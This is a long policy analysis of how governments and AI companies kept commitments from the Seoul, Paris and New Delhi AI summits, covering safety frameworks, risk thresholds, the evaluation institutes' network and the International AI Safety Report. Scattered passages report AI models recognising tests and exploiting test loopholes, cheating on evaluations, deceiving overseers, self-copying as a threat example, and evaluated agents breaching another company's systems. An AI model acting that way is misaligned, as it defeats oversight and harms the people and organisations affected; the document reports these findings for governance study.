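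Since no one can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, the Forum suggests full testing for one group of languages, basic testing for a second and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It would test more languages for attempts to get round safeguards, because an attacker can use a language that very few ordinary customers use.

This is advice on method and contains no results for any company's model, but it connects the two pledges in a way that nobody at the summit did. If developers follow it, the pledge on inclusion will have improved the tests behind their safety frameworks.

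### The thresholds governments were to propose

Under the Seoul pledge, companies' thresholds for intolerable risk should take account of advice from their home governments and agree with any relevant international agreements. The ministers at Seoul also hoped to have their own threshold proposals ready before the Paris summit. Together, these plans could have produced a common standard, with governments deciding what level of risk was too dangerous and companies showing how they would stay below it.

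The governments do not appear to have published any joint proposals, before Paris or since. At the end of the Seoul summit, the UK Government said in a press release that the next edition of the scientific report was also due in time for Paris, and it appeared on schedule. The report had a chair, a staff and a budget, while no one in particular was responsible for the thresholds.

Some of the work continued at the OECD, which held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI in 2024, but the consultation did not commit any government to a specific threshold. Companies instead wrote thresholds into their own frameworks, each in its own terms. Two companies can therefore test equally capable models and reach different conclusions about whether the models are too dangerous to release.

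California came closest to what the ministers had planned. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control. These closely resemble the two examples the ministers gave in Seoul. The law uses this definition to determine which risks companies must assess, but it leaves them to decide when a model is too risky to release.

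### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework. Eight of the Seoul signatories published no framework, which would be a violation for a company covered by either law.

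The Seoul pledge was to inform the public, but EU rules mainly require companies to inform the regulator. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a written framework, but they have to publish only a summary of it, and only where that helps to deal with the risks.

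The European code goes further than California's SB 53 on the hardest Seoul promise. Companies that sign the code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They still make that judgment themselves, but a regulator can now ask how they reached it. SB 53 has no such rule. It requires a developer to follow its own framework but sets no standard for how strict that framework must be.

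The idea of written safety frameworks predates the Seoul summit, so these laws cannot simply be credited to it. Anthropic published a framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed four days before the summit opened. EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act by December 2023. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would already have required written safety protocols when a state senator introduced it in February 2024, though the governor later vetoed it.

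The Seoul summit may have helped more modestly, by making safety frameworks common before legislators required them. Three leading companies had frameworks before the summit, and twelve did by the end of 2025. A law requiring what most large developers already do is much easier to pass than one that imposes a new burden. Some of the nine newcomers would probably have written frameworks anyway, because customers and regulators were beginning to ask for them. But several published theirs within days of the Paris deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul, so the deadline very likely had some effect.

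## The network of AI safety institutes

The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the Network of safety institutes, but the Network carried on. Its ten members published joint conclusions on testing six days before the leaders met, and a first guidance document in July 2026. By then they had dropped "safety" from the Network's name, and their joint work had shifted from severe risks toward measurement methods.

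### From Seoul to San Diego

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU announced only an ambition to develop a network, although the Council of the EU describes this in a timeline as an agreement to launch one. The Network began work six months later, in November 2024, and the European Commission set out its first tasks in a text that month. Members would work out together how to test large general-purpose models, so that their tests would eventually complement each other. They would also endorse a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, which the EU's AI Office had coordinated with the UK.

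Three joint testing exercises followed, each closer to the dangers that governments had discussed at Bletchley. In the first, according to Korea AISI, South Korea's safety institute, testers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 mathematics problems, reading exercises and general-knowledge questions. They found that testing in several languages was feasible but that the institutes needed to align their methods. In the second, they tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, with some tests for harmful answers and hacking skills. Imperfect translations and subjective grading made the results hard to compare. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the third exercise, on AI agents that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, had a strand on cybersecurity.

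The members published the third set of results when they met in Vancouver in July 2025. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described that meeting as advancing AI "safety science" and said the Network's work built on the Seoul Statement of Intent.

Five months later, in San Diego, the members confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government promised a renewed focus on the science of measurement and presented public trust as vital to AI adoption. The release does not contain the word "risk", and "safety" appears only in the old name. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, interpreted the decision as a change of mandate as well as name in *International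 network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

### The British and American institutes

The UK had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute by then, and in June 2025 the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The American change affected more than the name. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in its notice *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the commerce secretary told CAISI to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST says CAISI's aims in the Network are to promote technical practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Seoul Statement of Intent contains no such aims.

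Singh and colleagues say the institutes broadened their scope from concerns such as bias and freedom of speech to national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. But the institutes dropped some subjects in favour of others, so "broadened" is inaccurate. The change did little to weaken the Bletchley commitments, because the governments there had worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The British institute also kept working on the loss of human control over AI. In July 2025, after its renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend.

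Other members still use the name "AI safety institute", including Singapore, Canada and Australia, whose institutes all contributed to the Network's 2026 publications. At the New Delhi summit, Singapore also presented its plans for a second international scientific exchange on AI safety.

### Ten members, without India

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. That makes nine countries and the EU, though NIST calls them ten countries. Germany and Italy supported the plan in Seoul but now take part only through the EU. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul text, and it is not on the Australian list of those represented in Vancouver.

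On 23 July 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members, and India was still not one of them.

India has an AI Safety Institute, which IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced in January 2025, two months after the Network started work. It follows a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small centre coordinates research at universities and other partner institutions. It is therefore closer to a national research programme than to the British institute, which employs its own testers and has had access to unreleased models.

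Neither India nor the Network seems to have explained why India is not a member. India did not sign the Seoul Statement of Intent, but that cannot be the whole reason, since Kenya is a member and did not sign it either. The summit would have been an obvious occasion to join. Membership would have given India a say in how other governments test the foreign models it depends on, which is close to what its officials said developing countries lacked.

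### What the members agreed in February 2026

On 13 February 2026 the Network published the conclusions of its San Diego discussions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed on eight points. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and check the quality of their results. They should adapt the conditions of each test to its purpose, because measuring the most a model can do requires different settings from measuring how it performs in ordinary use. They should report each test separately and explain the main findings in words that non-specialists can follow. They should also estimate the uncertainty in their results and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

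Published AI test scores often lack an estimate of uncertainty. The Canadian institute shows why that matters in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on a different set of similar questions could plausibly fall anywhere between 74 and 89 per cent. Another model that scores 87 looks better, but the two ranges overlap so much that the difference may be luck. A government that set a safety limit at 85 per cent would then treat the two models differently for no good reason.

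The point about languages was close to the New Delhi agenda. The safety reason the Network's members gave for it was that a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use the model.

### Should a test start from a theory of harm?

The members left five questions open: which tests to run first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible a report template should be, how to test a whole product and not only the model inside it, and whether evaluations should use "risk models". These are theories of how the thing a test measures could lead to real harm.

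Suppose a new model solves 70 per cent of a public set of hacking puzzles, and the previous one solved 40 per cent. An evaluator without a risk model only reports the improvement, while an evaluator with one also asks how a criminal might use the new model to shut down a hospital. The criminal has to get into the network, move between machines unnoticed, and lock the patient records. Criminals can already get in with tools they buy online, so if the puzzles only cover that step, the higher score may mean little added danger. But if the new model can also move through the network unnoticed, which used to take a skilled hacker, the hospital is in much more danger, even if the puzzle score has barely changed.

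The argument against requiring risk models is that not every test is about risk. Some participants in San Diego pointed out that evaluators also measure how models do on public benchmarks, and there is little need for a risk model in a test of school mathematics. A risk model can also be wrong, which may lead testers to focus on one way a disaster could happen and miss another.

These are good reasons not to demand a risk model for every test, but they don't apply to tests for severe risks. The ministers in Seoul wanted to identify the level at which a model's risk becomes severe, and nobody can do that from a score alone. By early 2026 the Network's members were debating whether to use risk models, although their third joint testing exercise had already used threat modelling, which is much the same as risk modelling, according to Korea AISI.

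### The meeting planned for New Delhi

The members said in the February text that they would meet at the India AI Impact Summit to compare lessons, try out their approaches on real uses of AI and "agree priorities for the next phase". NIST also expected discussions there.

It is unclear whether the members met in New Delhi. Officials may have met privately, but no member appears to have published an account of a meeting or a list of priorities. The British institute's July report goes from the February text to a gathering in Seoul without mentioning New Delhi.

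Other groups that met alongside the summit left more of a record. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, held a council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February. Its co-chairs, from Network members Singapore and South Korea, issued a statement. GPAI (2026) describes its mission there as AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", the phrase the Declaration had cut. The Global South's research network on AI safety also launched on 20 February, according to a programme from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data.

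The only network in the Declaration is the International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which helps scientists use AI. According to *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, Singapore and Canada had co-chaired the working group behind this network with India. Both countries are also members of the safety institutes' Network. They were evidently able to get a network into the Declaration, so they either did not try to add the safety institutes' Network or tried and failed.

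### The guidance of July 2026

The UK had promised more detailed best-practice documents for later in 2026, and the first appeared in July, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks a model's answers. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments and businesses.

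Most of the advice is practical. Testers usually have to adjust their instructions to a model before it shows what it can do, and one of the most common mistakes is to do this with the same questions that produce the final score. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions. With a set of 100, a tester might use two to five for first trials, about 70 for adjusting the instructions, and the rest only once, for the final score. The guidance also warns that models can cheat, for example by looking up answers online, and may behave differently when something in a question suggests that it is a test.

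*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), guidance from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or how to interpret results, according to its summary. It also excludes studies of uplift and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

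The Seoul ministers' examples call for these last two tests. An uplift test measures whether a model gives meaningful help to, say, a group seeking a chemical weapon, and a propensity test measures whether it tends to do things like deceive the people overseeing it. An organisation could follow all of the Network's guidance and still learn little about either.

The choice is understandable because the Network expects new evaluators to run automated tests first, refers readers to other guides on agents and uplift, and may cover the excluded subjects later. Its members have already said they will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

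Members also published separate answers to some of the open questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) mainly advises testing a product in the setting where people will use it. A general model may invent a historical fact, but a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay out the wrong refund. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start by asking what decision the results will inform. The Canadian post recommends publishing as much as possible, except details that would help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

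The question about risk models received less attention. The guidance allows evaluators to use threat models when they choose a benchmark but does not require it. The Canadian institute refers readers to a post by the EU AI Office's safety unit about which risks or opportunities a test should address. The British institute's July report lists the other three posts but not this one.

### Who tests frontier models now

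The Bletchley promise was to test models both before and after release, but the Network's joint exercises did little for pre-release testing. In the first two exercises, the institutes tested models that anyone could already download, so the results came too late to affect the models' release.

Testing before release has depended mainly on the American and British governments and their arrangements with developers. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. Later that year, it and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Testing continued after both institutes changed their names. In September 2025, the American institute, now called CAISI, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek,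 which it could download without the company's help. Singh and colleagues, writing in April 2026, still describe the institutes as testing for national security risks.

The two institutes have also continued to work together. The Network's guidance cites their joint 2026 paper on how to read test logs. It also cites the British institute's finding that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A test that uses too little computing power can therefore make a dangerous model look safe, which is an argument for public bodies with the money to run larger tests.

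The EU relies on its AI Act, which *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav et al., 2026) calls the first binding framework of its kind. The Act places duties on developers and allows the AI Office to evaluate models itself. In July 2026 the European Commission published a plan for stronger scrutiny of advanced models before they reach the European market, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026). The EU thus has a firmer legal basis for testing than Britain, but most of the companies whose models it needs to test are American.

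Private evaluators may take over part of the institutes' job. By September 2026 the heads of several leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had called for outside organisations to work inside their companies and assess risks there. More than 100 researchers and practitioners welcomed this in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), but said the evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. A Brookings commentary published that month raises an objection in its title, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

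If these evaluators are independent, they could provide much of the external testing that governments wanted at Bletchley. But the promise was about what governments would do, and a company can withdraw the access it gives evaluators unless a government requires it to continue.

Governments have partly kept their promise on testing. The UK and the United States built real testing capacity and used it before some important releases, and the EU made evaluation a legal duty. Most other participants have contributed more to testing methods than to tests around release. The plan to share results with countries where people use the models is the hardest part to check. The Canadian institute names the Network's members as suitable recipients for sensitive findings, which suggests a channel for sharing them, but India and most other countries are not members.

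### A new label or a narrower mandate?

One explanation is that the technical work survived because the Network dropped the contested word "safety" from its name. The United States stayed in the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting, although its administration rejects global governance of AI. A body devoted to measurement is much easier for such a government to support. The Network has lost no members, and its members published more joint advice after the renaming than in the months before it.

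The other explanation is that the mandate narrowed along with the name. In Seoul, governments had considered sharing information about models and monitoring harms and safety incidents together. By mid-2025 they had carried out three joint testing exercises, the last on agents and cybersecurity. The British institute's July 2026 report does not mention a fourth, but describes a guidance document and blog posts, whose stated purpose is largely to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. Singapore and South Korea jointly tested agents, but as a project between two countries.

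The first explanation fits the national institutes better, and the second fits the Network. The British institute changed one word of its name and kept looking for dangerous capabilities. The Network has kept its members and still meets, but its joint work moved away from severe risks while models were becoming more capable. Better measurement helps with severe risks, because a government can't enforce a threshold it can't measure. But the members have not yet agreed on how to measure the particular dangers that led them to set up the Network.

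The guidance on agents should show whether this is a pause or a lasting change. The ministers in Seoul gave, as one example, a model that copies itself without permission, which is something an agent would do. If the members again leave out tests of how a model tends to behave, it will be hard to argue that the network has changed only its name.

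## The International AI Safety Report at the summit

The promise to support a shared scientific report has the clearest record of all the Bletchley promises. The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, sixteen days before the leaders met in New Delhi. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented it at the summit, and India's IT minister wrote one of its forewords, but the New Delhi Declaration does not mention the Report. The United States signed the Declaration but declined to back the Report.

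### Who writes the Report and who only comments

More than 30 researchers wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists first commented on early drafts of the sections. A complete draft then went to senior academics, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers used the comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content. Bengio bears final responsibility for it.

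The panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse policy. Its members need not be diplomats. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, for example, names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as its representative. A secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, supports the work.

The report's writers have to consider objections from governments' nominees, but they can keep a sentence if the evidence for it is good. For example, a nominee from a country whose companies publish powerful models for anyone to download might object to a sentence about how easily users can remove the safeguards. At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster and protects the text from political bargaining. But no government has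 accepted the wording, so a delegation that dislikes a finding can ignore it when negotiating a declaration.

An interim report appeared in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two short updates came out later that year, on 15 October and 25 November. The chair's office announced the second in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The team had concluded that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", according to *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview that the AI news site Transformer published on the day of the 2026 launch.

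### What the 2026 edition found

The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

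The report's main finding on biological weapons is that several companies could not rule out, from tests before release, that their new models would give a novice real help in building one. They therefore released the models in 2025 with extra safeguards. The finding doesn't show that anyone could have built a weapon with a model's help, and it remained hard to tell how far practical obstacles would still stop a novice.

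The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer, because criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such abilities.

The report's most important finding for the Bletchley promises was that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. A model that recognises a test might answer questions about weapons poorly, then answer them better for a customer after release. An institute could therefore test the model before release, as governments had wanted, and still miss the danger. Governments had also promised testing after release, and this finding is a reason to take that half of the promise seriously.

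Safeguards had improved but still had significant limitations. Harmful answers were harder to get than before, but attackers could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small, innocent-looking steps. Bengio told Transformer that capabilities were still advancing much faster than the means of managing the risks, which he thought left the next move "in the hands of the policymakers".

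Later evidence has superseded parts of this assessment, above all the judgment that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of human control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

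The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well. Bengio writes in his foreword that the team wanted to concentrate on frontier risks, where the uncertainty is greatest, and to complement other work, including the UN's. The Report cites the Bletchley Declaration in support of this focus. The change brought the Report closer to the summits' original subject at a time when the summits were moving away from it.

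Some of the Report's remaining content would have suited the Indian agenda well. It has a section on jobs, and the hosts could have supported a case for wider access by citing its estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### The reception in New Delhi

The official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said the findings would inform discussions at the summit. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase the Report.

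The Report had its own session on the morning of 20 February. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio gave an overview and then joined a panel with Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, Adam Beaumont, the director of the UK AI Security Institute, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had advised on the Report. Bengio also presented the findings at the summit's research symposium, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

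Bengio named agents as the biggest change since 2025. A chatbot user sees each answer before acting on it, but an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access. Beaumont was watching cybersecurity most closely. He had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks, but he worried about what would happen when hacking skills and autonomy came together.

Teo was the only minister on the panel, and her response was sympathetic but cautious. She pointed out that Singapore builds no aircraft but could not run a busy airport without caring how manufacturers build them. She also compares AI with an IKEA sofa in the official text, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026). IKEA tests the sofa so that the family who buys it doesn't have to, and she says people who use AI should have the same assurance.

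She wanted Southeast Asian governments to start with present dangers, such as abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks. Almost every policymaker she met was upset about the images, and she feared that without practical progress there, she would lose her colleagues' attention because "the conversation may feel too theoretical". This is a sensible way to build support for safety work, but the only minister who responded publicly to the Report made no new commitment and recommended starting with only part of what it covers.

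In his foreword to the Report, India's IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls safety and security "critical priorities" and writes that India has "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts". He also mentions three practical approaches the Report describes: model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. These closely match the earlier promises on testing, thresholds and company frameworks.

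The draft declaration that circulated one week later mentioned neither thresholds nor safety. In his foreword, Vaishnaw described the Report's contents and promised nothing himself. But the foreword shows that his ministry had not overlooked these subjects, and that India was willing to name them in a document that other governments did not have to sign.

The timing is a partial excuse, because the Report came out too late to shape a text under discussion since January, although governments' nominees had seen drafts of the Report. A sentence welcoming it would still have been easy to add, as the Seoul ministers had shown with the interim report.

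| Summit | Edition published just before | Treatment in the joint text |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim report | Ministers included it and planned further reports |
| Paris, February 2025 | First edition | Not mentioned |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second edition | Not mentioned |

India therefore followed the French precedent. The governments that had helped with the Report did not insist on a mention either. Twenty-seven of the 29 countries with nominees on the advisory panel signed the New Delhi Declaration, while Nigeria and Türkiye did not.

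Before the summit opened, Bengio told Transformer that he expected no treaties, but that coordination "can be informal" and that such events help it. By that standard the session was useful, because it brought a minister, the head of a safety institute and two of the Report's contributors together in public. It is hard to tell whether the session changed anyone's policy.

### The American refusal

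On the day of publication, Harry Booth reported in TIME that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed this, saying the American government had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The first edition had named the US Department of Commerce, which did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

The decision was isolated. The advisory panel's list has every other country that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including China, and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

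Washington gave no public reason, and TIME left open whether the United States objected to the content or was retreating from international agreements in general. There is good evidence of a general retreat. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January. In September 2025, people from several safety institutes discussed limits for AI at AI Safety Connect, an event alongside the UN General Assembly, but no American official spoke there, Axios (2025) reported. The same week, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed all multilateral initiatives to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

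This explanation is incomplete. The Report neither sets rules nor makes recommendations, and the United States has stayed in the Network of safety institutes, which is also an international technical project, and signed the New Delhi Declaration less than three weeks after the refusal. US officials may have disliked the Report's emphasis on risk, or its connection with a summit series that they wanted to redirect. Bengio's account that they commented on drafts and then withdrew is equally consistent with an objection to the text and with a late political decision.

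The refusal had little effect on the science. Researchers from Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. Booth called the decision largely symbolic. Bengio said that on understanding AI, "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

Government backing doesn't affect the quality of the evidence that models behave differently under test. But it gives officials a chance to challenge errors before publication, and makes it awkward for them to dismiss the findings afterwards as somebody else's opinion. It may also help if governments share what their own institutes have learned from testing. The American refusal matters most for this sharing, because the US institute does so much of the testing before release.

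A government that fully backs the Report has not agreed to act on it. According to its disclaimer, the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Nelson told the New Delhi session that she hoped the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines".

The Report's influence may be greater in national law than at summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion among AI policy specialists in July. The discussion touched on California's SB 53, whose incident-reporting rules draw partly on the Report, and some participants had noticed the Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) in Chinese AI law. If they are right, lawmakers in both leading AI countries have used a document that the American federal government would not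 support.

### The UN panel and the Singapore exchange

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established its own body to assess AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the New Delhi working group on safe and trusted AI, is also a member, according to Singh and Ravindran.

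The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights and child safety. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's statement in the press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

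In September the panel published its first shorter brief, on the Hugging Face breach. Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and Bengio said all three had been present together in a real system. The panel defines loss of control as when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, whereas the International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. The breach does not meet the Report's definition because people did halt the agents, but it makes the reassurance from early 2026 much less comforting.

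Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026. It led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including an official from India's IT ministry. The Consensus describes itself as a complement to the Report. It recommends, for example, research on tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. It also gives newer evidence on cybersecurity, reporting that with the latest models, the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software had risen by more than 1,000 per cent.

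| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Singapore's scientific exchange, 2025 |
| Main question | What are the risks at the frontier? | What are AI's opportunities, risks and effects? | Which safety research is most urgent? |
| Latest main publication | February 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
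| Next one | No announced date | In time for May 2027 | No announced date |

The Singapore document duplicates the Report least. The UN panel overlaps with the Report much more, since both cover biological risks, cyberattacks, jobs and personal autonomy, and neither makes recommendations. The UN panel has the better claim to speak for the whole world. The 41 countries that signed in New Delhi but took no part in the earlier promises have no nominee on the Report's panel, but they all belong to the General Assembly, which created the UN panel. However, the UN panel must also cover agriculture and culture, which may leave less room for frontier risks, and its mandate lasts only three years.

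The three documents also have contributors in common, so agreement among them should not count as three independent confirmations. Bengio leads two of them and sits on the Singapore steering committee, and several researchers worked on both the Report and the Consensus. Bengio also campaigns in his own name. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In New Delhi he acknowledged that he is biased, as everyone is, and argued that this is why a group has to check each claim.

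Other assessments are appearing outside this circle. One is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026) published through the World Internet Conference in Beijing, with Chinese and Western contributors.

### Will there be a 2027 edition?

No government appears to have announced a 2027 edition, a budget for one or a formal link to the Geneva summit. The UK government has agreed to provide the secretariat, with no fixed end date, until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the Report. The notice setting out this arrangement confirmed Bengio as chair only for 2025, but he also chaired the 2026 edition.

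Some signs suggest that the work is continuing. Bengio told the New Delhi session that he was committed to supporting such reporting. He also suggested adding a step between the science and the political decision, in which scientists would set out several policy options and their likely consequences without choosing one. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus still listed Stephen Clare, one of the Report's two lead writers, under the Report's name.

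The Report could move permanently to the UN panel, and their shared chair would make a merger easier. A merger would save experts from reviewing two similar drafts a year, but it would put the Report under an organisation whose role in AI governance the United States opposes. The Report might also lose its narrow focus on frontier AI.

Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. If the Geneva summit is to have a new edition of similar depth, work on it must already be under way.

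## Who keeps track of the promises between summits

No government or international body has the job of tracking what countries promise at the AI summits. The series has no permanent staff, and no summit appears to have opened with an official progress report on earlier promises. Each host chooses its summit's topics. Several outside organisations have begun or promised to keep a record, but none appears to have published a full account of what governments promised and what they then did.

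### How one host hands over to the next

The handover is informal and mostly between two governments. The handover to Switzerland is the best documented. In June 2025 the Swiss government said that it intended to host the 2027 summit and told two of its departments to start preparing, partly by working with India (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). The preparations were complete by January 2026, but the final decision was to come in New Delhi (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Swiss President Guy Parmelin then told leaders there that his country was ready to host (Swissinfo, 2026). There appear to be no published criteria for choosing a host.

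Overlap between hosts provides some continuity. The UK co-hosted the Seoul summit after hosting its own, and India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) will host in 2028 and says it will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. The Swiss announcements of August 2026, however, do not name a co-chair. At a May 2026 workshop, Swiss officials said Japan had expressed interest in hosting a later summit, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026).

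A co-chair can learn how to run a summit and may help write its declaration, but does not become responsible for promises made at earlier summits. The new host chooses the topics and the guest list. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* says previous summits "reflected the character of their hosts".

The documents are scattered too, so anyone who wants to know everything governments have promised has to compile a list from several countries' websites. The British government's website has the Bletchley texts and the list of companies that signed in Seoul. India's foreign ministry published the New Delhi Declaration, and the IndiaAI website lists the working groups' products.

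The closest thing to a progress report was a plan to ask a few leaders at the Seoul summit about their Bletchley commitments. No similar exercise is known to have taken place at the Paris or New Delhi summits.

### What India received from France

As co-chair in Paris, India gained experience of a large summit with a broad agenda. France does not seem to have given India a list of unfinished work, at least not one that either government has published.

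France had already made safety less prominent in the programme. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that the organisers dropped panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute, although safety was one of the summit's five tracks. They also moved a panel on the International AI Safety Report to a side event. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the change as a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* points out that the Paris Statement didn't even secure the next meeting. The series continued because India had offered to host.

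The risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul are an example of what can get lost this way. India had signed the Seoul text, so it did not need France to tell it about the plan. But no one was responsible for raising the thresholds again, and a host that preferred other subjects had no reason to. A list of unfinished work would have marked them as overdue, and India could have asked the other governments whether they still wanted them.

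### The case for a permanent staff

The most detailed proposals for fixing this come from two papers by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Velasco and colleagues published the first on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. They thought the loose format had worked well at first because hosts could organise a summit quickly and use the publicity to get commitments from companies and governments. But the first hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI, and later ones might not. Important work could also lapse if a new host had other priorities.

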